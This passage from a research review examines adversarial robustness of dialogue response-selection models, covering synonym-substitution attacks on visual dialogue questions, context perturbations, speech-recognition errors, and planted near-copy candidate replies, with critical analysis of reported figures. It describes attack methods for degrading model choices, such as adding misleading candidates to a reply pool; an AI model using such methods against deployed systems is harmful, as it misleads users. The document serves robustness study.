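Replacing a random word caused about four fifths of the drop in recall that the full attack did. On short film reviews, random replacement had accounted for only about a quarter of TextFooler's effect. The difference is probably due to length, because a six-word question has few words left once function words are excluded, and a random choice will often land on the one the search would have picked. For questions this short, an ordinary user who happens to prefer a different word can reduce recall nearly as much as an attacker can.

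The limits on similarity affect recall more than the search does. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 cut the number of successful attacks from 219 to 135 and the relative drop in recall from 10.8% to 6.0%. Looser limits also allow substitutions that change the meaning. With only the part-of-speech check, "Are they indoors?" became "Are they outdoors?", which has the opposite answer. A threshold of 0.1 allowed "titled" to become "untitled", and even the standard threshold of 0.5 allowed "Is her hair pulled back?" to become "Is her wig pulled back?". A reported drop in recall therefore depends partly on how much change in meaning the researchers accepted.

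### Did the questions still have the same answer?

Yu and Rieser had three raters judge each of 198 altered questions from the attack on MCA-I-H. On a scale from 1 to 4 (4 being "exactly the same meaning"), similarity in meaning averaged 3.56 when raters saw only the text and 3.52 when they also saw the picture. Fluency and grammar averaged 4.43 out of 5. Of the individual votes on whether the original answer was still correct, 82.0% were for "correct", 9.6% for "incorrect" and 8.4% for "unsure". By majority vote, the original answer was still correct for 86.4% of the questions. Raters could choose "unsure" if, for example, a question made no sense for the picture or was too ungrammatical to follow.

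These scores are much better than those of word-substitution attacks on longer texts, partly because many of the changes were tiny. The researchers sorted the successful attacks by type:

- 34.9% switched between British and American usage, as in "color" and "colour" or "bathroom" and "restroom";
- 34.3% used a synonym or near-synonym;
- 19.7% switched between singular and plural;
- 4.0% changed the degree of an adjective, as in "great" and "greater";
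- 7.1% made other changes, such as a different tense.

The first group is the clearest evidence of over-sensitivity. When "What color is the plane?" became "What colour is the plane?", the model's answer changed from "White" to "Not sure", even though the spelling doesn't change the question's meaning. The singular and plural group is weaker evidence, because "Is the dog…?" and "Are the dogs…?" can have different answers if the picture contains two dogs.

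The types and ratings allow a rough correction of the 4.8-point fall in MCA-I-H's R@1. If 86.4% of the successful attacks left the answer correct, about 4.1 of those points were genuine errors. Counting only the changes between British and American usage leaves about 1.7 points. Both estimates are approximate, especially because the 198 successful attacks amount to 9.6% of the 2,064 validation examples, twice the net fall in R@1, and the paper does not explain the difference.

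The ratings also only partly settle whether the attacks are valid. Raters judged whether the original answer still suited the altered question, but did not compare it with the other 99 candidates, one of which might now have suited the question better. The researchers conclude that people would not detect the attacks, but they did not ask anyone to pick altered questions out from ordinary ones. The ratings support the narrower claim that a user could plausibly have asked most of the altered questions.

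### Can the two sets of results be compared?

If the Ubuntu figures refer to recall at 1, the smallest of them, 31.5, exceeds the largest drop in visual dialogue, whether measured in points (10.5) or as a relative drop (22.5%). This does not show that text-only models are more fragile, because some differences between the two tasks would widen the gap and others would narrow it.

Visual dialogue should be easier to attack than the standard Ubuntu test because it has more candidates and some are very close to the true answer. The true answer is ranked against 99 others, some of them almost interchangeable with it, so a small change in score can reverse their order. On the Ubuntu test, a fitting reply should outscore the nine unrelated candidates by a wider margin.

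On the other hand, an Ubuntu context gives an attacker far more words to change than a six-word question does. Limits on those changes also affect the drop. In visual dialogue, the strictest similarity threshold reduced it to about half of what the attack achieved with no checks. Without knowing whether the Ubuntu attacks changed words, how many they changed, and how closely the results resembled the originals, we cannot tell how much of the larger drop comes from a weaker model and how much from a less restricted attack.

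The picture probably explains little of the difference, even though it gives the model evidence that word substitutions cannot change. MCA-H, which has no picture, lost 14.8% of its R@1 to TextFooler, only slightly more than the 13.8% that MCA-I-H lost.

A random-word control on Ubuntu would be especially informative. Ubuntu offers many more words to choose from than short questions do, so finding the important ones should matter more, as it did for film reviews. If random substitutions reduced recall nearly as much as targeted ones on Ubuntu too, the main weakness would be a general sensitivity to wording, and an attacker would gain little from querying the model.

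### Later tests of rewording

Few later studies attack response selection by querying the model. Deng, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking the Dialogue System at Smart Home*, imagine a malicious robot that poses as part of a household system and replaces key words with synonyms as people talk to the other robots. The attack has to work in real time, so the researchers designed it to be fast as well as to preserve grammar and meaning. But they tested it on standard text-classification datasets, so their success rate doesn't measure how often a system would choose the wrong reply.

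In more recent work on attacking document-search rankings, Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025) study corpus poisoning, in which an attacker adds a few malicious documents to a search engine's collection. Earlier attacks of this kind used a model's gradients to choose word substitutions, but they search for changes in the vector space that the search engine uses to compare texts. Corpus poisoning is similar to planting a reply among a chatbot's candidates. It differs from the attacks on visual dialogue, which reword the user's question instead of adding text to the collection.

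Two tests from 2024 are closer to response selection, but both use changes chosen in advance, without querying the model. *Evaluation of the Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based Visual Dialog System* (Yu, Cheng and Chu) tested BLIP-2, which combines an image model with a large language model and had not been trained on visual dialogue. BLIP-2 ranked the 100 candidate answers by the probability its language model assigned to each. The attack found words in the dialogue history that referred to something in the current question and replaced them with close synonyms, such as "grownup" for "adults". NDCG rose from 13.9 to 16.8.

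The result is weak evidence that large language models resist synonym attacks. The researchers suggest that the language model understood the synonyms and that these helped to fill out the history, but a simpler explanation is that the system's scores were already too low to fall much. The system ranked the true answer first for only 15.9% of questions, compared with 42% to 51% for the trained models that Yu and Rieser attacked. A few clumsy synonyms raised NDCG by 2.9 points, about ten times the gain from switching to a language model more than twice as large, which raised it only to 14.2. Even distorting the picture, with full access to the model's parameters, lowered NDCG only to 13.5, as one would expect if the system was barely using the picture.

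The other test covers seven text-only models. *Persona-centric Metamorphic Relation guided Robustness Evaluation for Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker has a short written profile, or persona. The model picks a reply that fits both the persona and the context. The researchers replaced the persona with a reworded version from the dataset and counted how often the model chose a different reply. This needs no labels because it compares the model's two choices with each other rather than with the true reply.

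Rewording the persona changed the chosen reply in 20% to 34% of cases. The model with the highest rate, 33.6%, was based on DialogLM, a language model pre-trained on long conversations, so pre-training on conversations did not guarantee stability. DIM, an older model with no pre-training, changed its choice in 25.0% of cases, and the steadiest BERT-based model did so in 20.2%. Replacing the speaker's persona with the conversation partner's changed the choice in 38% to 48% of cases, so rewording the persona had more than half the effect of replacing it.

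The reworded personas did not always keep the original meaning. "I am afraid of heights" became "I have acrophobia", which is a fair paraphrase, but in another example a fondness for the television series *One Tree Hill* became a general interest in cinema, and a favourite colour, purple, became a love of grapes. In the correct reply for that conversation, the speaker was watching *One Tree Hill*, their favourite show, so the reworded persona gave less evidence for that reply. The reply the model chose instead was still poor. When asked how it was today, it answered that it had never heard of them and worked part-time as a doctor, although the persona described a nurse.

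A changed reply does not always mean that a correct one was lost. The model may have been wrong both times, or may have switched to another suitable reply, and Chen and colleagues found that recall at 1 fell by less than the rate of changed replies would suggest. Recall can therefore hide many changed replies. If a rewording makes a model wrong on ten conversations and right on ten others, its recall stays the same even though twenty users get a different reply.

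## What happens when turns are removed, reordered or corrupted?

An attacker can also damage the context by applying a fixed rule to every conversation, such as removing early turns, moving words around or adding typing errors. This doesn't require searching for the words that most affect the model's output. Speech-recognition errors can do similar damage. In one test on the second version of the Ubuntu corpus, removing early turns lowered R10@1 from 82.8% to 69.0%, while adding typing errors lowered it only to 80.8%. The two falls should be interpreted differently, because a reader can usually still understand text with typing errors, whereas a missing turn may have contained the fact that made the true reply right.

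Whether the right reply should change depends on the damage:

- Shuffling the earlier turns should rarely change it if the latest message stays last. It can when the order carries meaning, for instance when a user reports that a fix worked and then that the fault came back.
- Removing early turns should not change it if the later ones are enough. If they are not, even a perfect model may have no basis for picking the true reply.
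- Inserting an irrelevant turn should not change it, unless that turn comes last and looks like a new question.
- Swapping neighbouring words or dropping function words should rarely change it. Deleting words at random can remove what the user was asking about.
- Typing and speech-recognition errors should not change it as long as a person could still work out the message.

### Damaged contexts in four collections

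*DialAug* (Poddar, Wang and Reinspach, 2022), from Amazon, reports the broadest test on models that rank replies. The researchers trained a BERT dual encoder on ordinary conversations, then damaged the test contexts in five ways, one at a time, leaving the candidate replies unchanged. One method removed a random number of early turns. The other four altered words at a rate of 30%, by deleting them, reordering them, introducing typing errors or substituting synonyms.

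Of the four collections, V2 and DSTC7 contain Ubuntu chat. V2 is the second version of the original corpus, and DSTC7 is a smaller set made for a research competition. In Advising, students ask which classes to take, and in Taskmaster, people buy cinema tickets. The table gives recall at 1 as a percentage, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

| Test context | Ubuntu V2 | Ubuntu DSTC7 | Advising | Taskmaster |
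|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 10 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| Undamaged | 82.8 | 56.7 | 21.1 | 87.8 |
| Early turns removed | 69.0 (−13.8) | 42.3 (−14.4) | 18.4 (−2.7) | 76.5 (−11.3) |
| Words deleted | 69.6 (−13.2) | 52.3 (−4.4) | 15.5 (−5.6) | 79.5 (−8.3) |
| Words reordered | 79.6 (−3.2) | 47.9 (−8.8) | 14.8 (−6.3) | 76.5 (−11.3) |
| Typing errors | 80.8 (−2.0) | 48.0 (−8.7) | 18.3 (−2.8) | 87.6 (−0.2) |
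| Synonyms | 79.6 (−3.2) | 51.6 (−5.1) | 19.6 (−1.5) | 84.6 (−3.2) |

Removing early turns did the most damage on both Ubuntu sets and tied for the most on Taskmaster. On Advising, reordering words did more damage. It lowered the score by only 6.3 points, but that is a relative drop of 30%, compared with 4% on Ubuntu V2. The Advising test has just 500 contexts, so one point is five conversations and the smaller differences mean little.

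The same perturbation can have quite different effects on similar datasets. Deleting words lowered performance by three times as many points on Ubuntu V2 as on Ubuntu DSTC7, while reordering words lowered it by less than half as many. The DSTC7 model had a tenth as many training examples and had to rank ten times as many candidates, which might explain why it was more fragile overall, but not why deleting words affected it less.

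Poddar and colleagues also tested a poly-encoder, a bigger model that compares context and reply in more detail than a dual encoder, but it did not solve the problem. With early turns removed, it scored 69.2% on Ubuntu V2, almost the same as the dual encoder, and with typing errors it did worse on Ubuntu DSTC7, at 45.2%. The paper does not give the poly-encoder's scores on undamaged conversations, so how far its scores fell is unknown.

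The synonym test provides part of the random-word control that was missing for Ubuntu. Replacing 30% of the words with random synonyms lowered performance on V2 by 3.2 points, far less than the reductions Li and colleagues reported for their attacks. If those attacks substituted words, and the figures refer to recall at 1, choosing the right words must have greatly increased their effect, as it did for film reviews. But the comparison is loose, because the models differ and Poddar and colleagues did not run a targeted attack on theirs.

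Removing turns can hurt a model because the turns contained information it needed, or because it is not used to such short contexts. Retraining can fix only the second problem, so it helps to tell the two apart. When Poddar and colleagues also trained the model on shortened contexts, it recovered 3.1 of the 13.8 points lost on Ubuntu V2, but 9.2 of the 11.3 lost on Taskmaster. Much of the Ubuntu loss therefore probably came from missing information, which would also cost a person some accuracy on the same shortened chats.

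### Typing errors and misheard speech

In their tests on Persona-Chat, Chen and colleagues also swapped two neighbouring letters in every word of the latest turn, so that "change" became "chnage". Depending on the model, this changed the chosen reply in 33% to 43% of cases when the model also had the speaker's persona, and in 54% to 67% when it had the conversation partner's persona instead. As in their other tests, recall at 1 fell by less.

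The persona probably makes up for some of the damage. Garbling only the speaker's persona changed 34% to 41% of choices, but garbling both the persona and the latest turn changed 69% to 79%. The models depended more on the latest turn when they had the partner's persona, which may be because that persona gives fewer clues to what the speaker would say.

Transcribing speech adds errors that are harder to undo. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2020) tested TransferTransfo in *Are Neural Open-Domain Dialog Systems Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*. The model is based on an early version of GPT and can both write replies and choose among candidates. They trained it on typed conversations from the Topical-Chat collection. People then read aloud 40 dialogues from each of the collection's two test sets, and one of Amazon's transcription systems transcribed the recordings. With five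 candidates, recall at 1 fell from 76.3% to 65.6% on one set and from 78.6% to 69.4% on the other.

Part of the loss came from missing punctuation, which raw transcripts usually lack. Removing punctuation from typed messages lowered scores on the two full test sets by 4.0 and 2.9 points. The effect was larger for messages of several sentences, in which punctuation separates the sentences. The researchers also simulated recognition errors at different rates. On the first full test set, recall fell from 73.7% to 66.6% when about one word in ten was wrong and to 60.0% when three in ten were.

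During testing the model received only the user's latest message, so earlier turns could not help it recover from an error. A system that uses the whole conversation might do better, unless the earlier turns were also transcribed wrongly. Some transcripts would confuse a person too. In one, a remark about something costing $110 million was transcribed as "hungry and 10 medium", and when the model generated its own reply, it produced a question about food.

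*A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022) also lists speech recognition errors among the reasons a BERT ranker chose wrong responses, along with misjudging when the user has finished speaking. In *How Robust r u?* (2021), models were worse at choosing the piece of knowledge needed for a reply in spoken conversations than in written ones, although the two test sets also differed in other ways.

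*What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?* (2025) notes that recognition errors still cause spoken dialogue systems to respond wrongly. It also found that people listening in order to reply attend to different kinds of words than people transcribing. The share of misheard words is therefore only a rough guide to how badly the reply will be affected, because some words matter much more to the reply than others.

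### Attacks on questions that need the history

Damage to earlier turns may have little effect because the latest message makes sense without them. This is common in visual dialogue, where Yu and Rieser's attack on the history hardly ever changed the top answer. *History for Visual Dialog* (Agarwal, Bui and colleagues, 2020) collected questions that do need the history by showing people a picture and a question without the earlier turns and asking whether they could answer. The set, VisDialConv, covers 97 dialogues and contains only questions on which at least two of three people agreed.

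In *The Dialog Must Go On*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2022) used this set to test two attacks on the history. Their models normally generate answers, but for this test they ranked the 100 candidate answers by probability. The first attack took words in the history that referred to things in the current question and replaced them with close synonyms, as the 2024 test of BLIP-2 did. The second randomly hid 10% to 40% of the history's tokens (words or parts of words) and used BERT to fill the gaps. Neither attack queried the model under test.

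The researchers report only NDCG, which gives partial credit for other relevant answers. The score of a "teacher" model trained on dialogues written by people fell from 56.55 to 52.60 when the attack replaced references. When the attack replaced random tokens, the score fell to 54.69 at a rate of 10%, 52.86 at 20%, 49.41 at 30% and 45.04 at 40%. The right answer should still be right after the synonyms are substituted, but at the higher rates BERT's predictions may well erase the detail the question depends on.

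A "student" model, also trained on 11.7 million machine-generated questions and answers, scored 59.30 before any attack, 55.44 with replaced references and 48.00 with 40% random tokens. Kang and colleagues conclude that the extra training made the model more robust. The student did score higher than the teacher under every attack, but mostly because it started higher. Replacing references lowered its score by 3.9 points, compared with 4.0 for the teacher, and 40% random tokens lowered it by 11.3, compared with 11.5.

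NDCG may also understate how much the history matters. On the full validation set, Agarwal and colleagues found that giving a model the history as well as the picture raised recall at 1 from 46.0% to 51.1%, but NDCG only from 59.9 to 60.3. *Modality-Balanced Models for Visual Dialogue* (2020) found that models given less history tended to score higher on NDCG and lower on the other measures. One reason may be that NDCG rewards generic answers, which are often acceptable whatever was said earlier. An attack on the history could therefore lower a model's recall more than its NDCG suggests.

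### Evidence from models that write their replies

Two of the best-known studies of damaged contexts tested models that generate replies instead of ranking them. Niu and Bansal tested two of these models on Ubuntu chat. VHRED is a recurrent network with a random component that varies its replies, and Reranking-RL was trained with reinforcement learning to avoid dull replies. They measured how well the technical verbs in each reply, such as "install", matched those in the true reply. They reported this as an F1 score, in percent, which combines the share of the model's verbs that are correct with the share of correct verbs that it produced.

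| Change to the context | Should the reply change? | VHRED | Reranking-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.94 | 5.67 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | No | 6.10 | 5.49 |
| Function words dropped | No | 5.49 | 5.51 |
| Words and phrases paraphrased | No | 5.38 | 5.28 |
| Whole sentences paraphrased | No | 4.25 | 4.47 |
| Grammatical errors added | No | 5.60 | 5.33 |
| Verb negated | Yes | 6.06 | 5.61 |
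| Word replaced with its opposite | Yes | 5.85 | 5.68 |

Paraphrasing whole sentences lowered scores the most, by a relative 28% for VHRED. Part of that drop came from the poor quality of the paraphrases, which a neural network wrote and people rated only 3.26 out of 5. Negations and opposites, which should have led to different replies, made no statistically significant difference to the scores.

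A model's replies can change even when its score does not. Niu and Bansal also measured how similar each model's replies were before and after a change to the input, where 1 means identical. For VHRED, the similarity was 0.71 when they swapped neighbouring words and 0.69 when they negated the verb, so reversing the meaning of a message changed the replies only slightly more than swapping words did.

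In a second task, two copies of the program DynoNet talk to each other to find the one entry that their private databases share. They succeeded 94% of the time. When the researchers replaced every word except the names of things in the databases with a random one, the copies succeeded 95% of the time. DynoNet was ignoring everything in the messages except the names, which could be mistaken for extreme robustness if these two figures were the only evidence.

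Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, tried ten kinds of damage on three generating models: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention and a small transformer. They shuffled or reversed the turns, dropped the first or the last, or kept only the last. Within every turn, they shuffled or reversed the words, or dropped 30% of the words, all the nouns or all the verbs. They then measured how much this raised the perplexity of the true reply,

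PPL = exp( −(1/m) Σ log P(yᵢ | U, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ),

where y₁ to yₘ are the reply's tokens and U is the context. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones.

On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, the transformer's perplexity was 28.73. Shuffling the words within turns raised it by 0.15, shuffling the turns by 0.82, and dropping the last turn by 2.43. For the LSTM with attention, which started at 29.65, the same changes added 2.82, 2.54 and 4.84. Sankar and colleagues conclude that these models leave much of the information in the history unused, and that the transformer may treat a turn as little more than a bag of words.

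The models used the history more on tasks that required it. On MutualFriends, where two people work out which friend they have in common, keeping only the last turn raised the perplexity of the LSTM with attention from 10.60 to 42.73. On artificial restaurant bookings, shuffling the turns raised the plain LSTM's perplexity from 1.28 to 44.89, but the transformer's only from 1.07 to 1.45.

These perplexity figures cannot be converted into recall, because perplexity depends only on the probability of the true reply, while recall depends on how that reply ranks against the others. Shuffling the transformer's input turns, for example, raised its perplexity from 28.73 to 29.55. Even this small rise makes a 15-token reply (28.73/29.55)¹⁵, or about 0.66, times as probable as before. In a system that ranked candidates by probability, the true reply could lose its place if the wrong replies kept their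 probabilities, but its rank would not change if theirs fell by the same factor.

The claim about word order also holds only in some cases. Reordering words lowered the score of Poddar and colleagues' BERT ranker only slightly on Ubuntu V2 but by 11.3 points on Taskmaster, so the ranker was using word order in at least some conversations. *Word Order's Impacts* (2024) found that ChatGPT, a larger generative model, also uses word order, though much more on some datasets than on others.

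There is less evidence on how the order of turns affects ranking, because DialAug removed turns but did not shuffle them. Whang and colleagues argue that BERT-based rankers neglect the sequence of a conversation, but their evidence comes from changing the candidate responses. In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020), the perplexity of generative models trained on shuffled dialogues was, on average, within two points of that of models trained on ordered ones. *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* (2020) tested models that label each utterance in a conversation. Their performance fell most when only the test dialogues were shuffled, and less when the training dialogues were shuffled too. Some of the damage from shuffling a test set must therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of order. There is also little evidence on how inserted turns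 affect ranking, because most experiments with them concern large language models.

### Robust, or ignoring the history?

Researchers disagree about whether a small fall in performance is a good sign. Poddar and colleagues treat it as a sign of robustness, while Sankar and colleagues assume that a model whose performance barely changes when they destroy some information was barely using it. Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog*, count a larger fall as an improvement. They repeated the ten kinds of damage but measured reply quality instead of perplexity, which they considered unsuitable for dialogue. After they let one model attend to individual words, its average fall on Persona-Chat grew from 13.80 to 17.15 points, which they took as evidence that it used the context more effectively.

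How to interpret an unchanged score depends on what was changed. If a model scores the same after losing every noun, it probably wasn't using the nouns, whereas a model that scores the same despite typing errors may simply be able to cope with them. Shuffled turns and randomly deleted words fall between these cases, because the information they destroy matters only in some conversations.

A useful first check is to remove the history and see whether the score falls. Suppose two models both score 80%, and both score 78% when the earlier turns are shuffled. If the first falls to 60% with only the latest message and the second stays at 79%, the first was using the history and was robust to the shuffling, while the second barely used the history. DialAug reports a similar test, in which removing early turns lowered its ranker's score on Ubuntu V2 by 13.8 points. Reordering words lowered the score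 much less, which can't be because the ranker didn't use the history, though it may be because the ranker was not very sensitive to word order.

A paired test separates the two explanations more directly. The tester edits the same turn in two ways, one that leaves the right reply unchanged and one that makes a different candidate right. In an invented example, a user says early on, "my laptop has no CD drive", and later asks, "so how do I install it?" The right reply is to write the installer to a USB stick, and one of the wrong candidates is to burn it to a CD. Changing the early turn to "this laptop came without a CD drive" keeps the USB reply right. Changing it to "my laptop has a CD drive but no USB ports" makes the CD reply right instead.

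| After the harmless edit | After the edit that changes the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still picks USB | Switches to CD | The model uses the turn and copes with rewording |
| Still picks USB | Still picks USB | The model ignores the turn, or the part that changed |
| Switches to CD | Switches to CD | The model reacts to the wording, whatever it means |

One conversation proves little, so the tester needs many and should count a conversation as passed only if the model gets all three versions right. A model that ignores the turn would fail every time, because it gives the same reply to versions that need different ones. To use the standard Ubuntu test for this, someone would first have to write a candidate reply that fits each altered conversation.

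The measured effect of changing a turn will also be smaller if the test includes conversations that don't depend on that turn. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), reordering turns in the dialogues used to train a model to follow instructions mainly reduced consistency on the 20% of test dialogues that depended most on their history.

Chen and colleagues' work with personas comes closest to a paired test on ranking models. For each of their seven models, replacing the speaker's persona with the partner's changed the chosen reply 15 to 19 percentage points more often than rewording it did. The models therefore respond to the persona's content as well as its wording. But Chen and colleagues expected the same reply in both cases, and a changed choice doesn't show whether the new reply was right.

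## What happens when a wrong reply resembles the conversation?

In one unaltered example from the E-commerce corpus, a customer asks for a discount on some nuts, hears about coupons, and then asks how many nut clips come with the order. The right reply is "One clip for every package". Yuan and colleagues found that SMN gave this reply a matching score of 0.832 and DAM gave it 0.854, but both models scored a wrong reply offering a $1 coupon higher, at 0.925 and 0.947. The coupon reply would have suited an earlier part of the conversation, and it shares more words with the conversation than the right reply does.

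Wrong replies that resemble the conversation are rare in the Ubuntu test, because its wrong candidates come from unrelated conversations. Researchers have therefore created them by adding words from the conversation to the candidates, by copying a whole utterance from it, or by asking people to write replies that sound relevant but are wrong. All three methods leave the context intact and need no queries to the model. Copying lowered scores the most. Replacing just one of the nine wrong candidates with a copied utterance lowered BERT's R10@1 on Ubuntu from 82.0% to 19.9%.

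### Adding words to every candidate

Yuan and colleagues trained their models on the usual Ubuntu data and changed only the test data. They picked one, two or three words at random from the context and appended them to every candidate reply, right or wrong. In the earlier example about moving drives, the true reply might become "I guess I could just get an enclosure and copy via USB drives", and the wrong reply about killing a process would also end with a word from the conversation. A person would still choose the true reply, so a model that changes its choice is over-sensitive.

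The table gives R10@1 in percent. The last column gives the drop in percentage points, with the relative drop in brackets.

| Model | Unaltered | One word | Two words | Three words | Drop with three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMN | 72.6 | 66.2 | 63.8 | 57.1 | 15.5 (21%) |
| DUA | 75.2 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 52.7 | 22.5 (30%) |
| DAM | 76.7 | 67.5 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 22.4 (29%) |
| MRFN | 78.6 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 58.2 | 20.4 (26%) |
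| MSN | 80.0 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 64.6 | 15.4 (19%) |

A single random word lowered the score of MSN, the best of the five models, below the unaltered score of SMN, the oldest. With three words, R10@2 fell by 9.7 to 16.3 points, less than R10@1 did, so some true replies that lost first place dropped only to second.

Adding words from the conversation to every candidate can change the ranking, probably because the words raise some scores more than others. Suppose the true reply scores 0.90 and a wrong one scores 0.40. Such a word might raise the true reply only to 0.91, because it already had a lot in common with the conversation, but raise the wrong one to 0.92, because it had nothing in common with the conversation before. A candidate's length may matter too, since one extra word makes up a larger share of a short reply than of a long one.

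With nine wrong candidates, even a small chance of each one overtaking the true reply can add up to a large loss. DAM's drop of 22.4 points with three words equals 29% of the contexts it had previously got right. If the wrong candidates were independent of each other, a chance of about 4% for each would be enough to cause this loss.

The experiment does not establish that overlap with the conversation causes the damage. The models had not seen sentences ending in a stray word during training, and that unfamiliarity alone could explain it. Appending words from unrelated conversations would have distinguished the two explanations, but Yuan and colleagues report no such control.

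They conclude that a model becomes more robust if it filters out irrelevant utterances, as their own MSN does. MSN has the highest score in every column, but it also had the highest score to begin with. With three words it lost 15.4 points, almost the same as SMN, which has no filter. It lost more than SMN with one word (9.3 points against 6.4) and with two (13.8 against 8.8). MSN did clearly better than DUA, DAM and MRFN with three words, but with one word it lost about as much as DAM.

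The drops are also not strictly comparable. Yuan and colleagues copied the other four models' unaltered scores from the original papers, but ran the attacked tests themselves with the published code. If a rerun model was slightly weaker than the published one, the difference would look like damage from the attack. Comparing only the attacked scores avoids this. When the attack went from one word to three, MSN lost 6.1 points, MRFN 7.2, SMN 9.1, DUA 11.3 and DAM 13.2. This comparison is better evidence for MSN, although it leaves out the effect of the first word.

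Testing whether the filter is responsible would require removing it from MSN and repeating the attack. Yuan and colleagues removed it only for the unaltered E-commerce test, where R10@1 fell from 60.6% to 55.4%. The filter therefore makes the model more accurate, but its effect on robustness is unknown. It could only be a partial defence, because it removes utterances from the context and does not change the candidates. An appended word loses its match only if the filter removes the utterance it came from.

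Inserting a query's words into an unrelated passage can still raise its rank in some search systems. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted a user's query three times at the start of unrelated passages. MonoT5-base, a model that reranks search results, ranked such a passage first 29.3% of the time and in the top five 61.2% of the time. GPT-4o, which graded passages for relevance from 0 to 3, never gave one more than a 1.

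### Copying a whole utterance

Whang and colleagues made a simpler change. For each Ubuntu test context, they replaced one wrong reply with an utterance picked at random from the conversation. They also kept the utterance in the context, in case it was needed to find the true reply. The true reply and the other eight wrong replies did not change.

The table shows the results for models with ordinary training on response selection, with and without post-training on Ubuntu chat.

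| Model | R10@1, unaltered | R10@1, with copy | MRR, unaltered | MRR, with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.0 | 19.9 | 0.887 | 0.561 |
| BERT, post-trained | 86.2 | 20.3 | 0.915 | 0.573 |
| ELECTRA | 82.6 | 30.4 | 0.890 | 0.614 |
| ELECTRA, post-trained | 86.1 | 32.9 | 0.914 | 0.636 |

R10@1 fell by 58 percentage points on average, a relative drop of 69%. Scores on the unaltered test did little to predict this drop. The gap between BERT and ELECTRA grew from 0.6 points before the attack to 10.5 points after it. Post-training raised BERT's score by 4.2 points on the unaltered test but by only 0.4 points when the candidates included a copy.

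BERT's MRR reveals where the true replies went. The 19.9% of contexts in which the true reply still came first contribute 0.199 to the MRR of 0.561. The other 80.1% contribute the remaining 0.362, so their average reciprocal rank is

(0.561 − 0.199) / (1 − 0.199) ≈ 0.45.

A true reply in second place has a reciprocal rank of 0.5, and one in third place has only 0.33, so an average of 0.45 requires at least 71% of these true replies to have come second. Adding them to the replies in first place gives an R10@2 of at least 77%. So in most of the contexts that BERT got wrong, only one candidate outranked the true reply. It was almost certainly the copy, because the other wrong replies had not changed.

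BERT ranked the copy above the true reply in roughly three out of four contexts that it would otherwise have got right. It kept about a quarter of its original score of 82.0%, whereas choosing between the two replies at random would have kept about half, or 41%. ELECTRA kept 37% of its original score, so it too usually ranked the copy higher.

A reply that repeats an earlier utterance, such as "thanks" or "ok", may still be a good one. Whang and colleagues chose which utterances to copy at random, so some of the copies must have been reasonable replies, especially in chat, where many messages are short. These cases probably account for little of a 62-point drop, since most technical questions and instructions make no sense as replies to the conversation they came from.

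Two later studies repeated the test on Persona-Chat. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *PNEG*, found that recall at 1 fell from 81.5% to 31.6% for a model trained with random negatives. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, found a much smaller drop with a BERT model, but their figures contain an error. They list an R10@1 of 90.5% and an MRR of 0.820 for the attacked test, although MRR can never be lower than recall at 1. If the two columns are swapped, R10@1 fell from 91.4% to 82.0%. But the MRR before the attack would then be 0.963, above the maximum of 0.957 for an R10@1 of 91.4%. This result deserves less weight than the other two because its figures are inconsistent either way.

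### Would a filter solve the problem?

A dialogue system could easily delete any candidate reply that repeats an earlier message word for word. This filter would defeat the test as Whang and colleagues designed it, but it would not help if the model also gives higher scores to replies that are only similar to a message.

The developers of the chatbot Replika found that their retrieval model often repeated or rephrased what the user had just said. Asked "What is the purpose of living?", it might return "What is the purpose of existence?" instead of an answer. Fedorenko, Smetanin and Rodichev (2017) call this the "echoing problem" in *Avoiding Echo-Responses in a Retrieval-Based Conversation System*.

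To measure the problem, they trained a dual encoder on 79 million pairs of tweets and replies, with random negatives. The model scores a candidate by the cosine similarity between its vector and the message's, which is highest when the vectors point in the same direction. They tested it on 509 short exchanges. For each message, the model ranked all the available replies and all the messages, including the one it was answering.

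On average, fewer than one candidate ranked above the user's own message. The message also scored 0.15 higher than the true reply, on a scale from −1 to 1. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers paid little attention to echoing because their tests used few wrong replies, and these seldom resembled the context.

They also tried removing any candidate identical to the user's message. The true reply was then in the top two for 26% of messages, up from 18%, but in the top ten for only 48%, up from 45%. Average precision, which equals the reciprocal rank when there is one right answer, rose from 0.12 to 0.16. Removing the copy moves every candidate below it up one place, which helps most when the true reply was just behind it, but many true replies were much further down.

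Some of the remaining candidates still resembled the message. For "Lunch was delicious", the next two suggestions after the exact copy were "I want to buy lunch" and "Take me to dinner". The clearest near-copies came from a second version of the model, which Fedorenko and colleagues trained on harder wrong replies but not on copied messages. For "What is the purpose of dying?", its top three candidates were the question itself, "What is the purpose of living?" and "What is the purpose of existence?" An exact-match filter would have removed only the copied question.

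A stricter filter could remove any reply too similar to the message, but it would also remove good answers. A useful reply often repeats some of the question's words, and the best reply to "Hello" may be "Hello". The developer would have to choose a threshold that separates near-copies from relevant answers, which is much the same task the model is failing at.

Near-copies can also get into a real system by accident. If a chatbot draws its replies from old conversations, its pool of candidate replies will contain questions from people who had the same problem as the current user. An attacker could add more such questions without knowing exactly what any future user will write.

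### Seven kinds of plausible mistake

Besides copies and near-copies, misleading replies include candidates that stay on topic but get a fact, a tense or a speaker wrong. Han, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model*, studied such mistakes in Korean. They sorted the frequent errors in an internal service's logs into seven types and had people write new examples of each.

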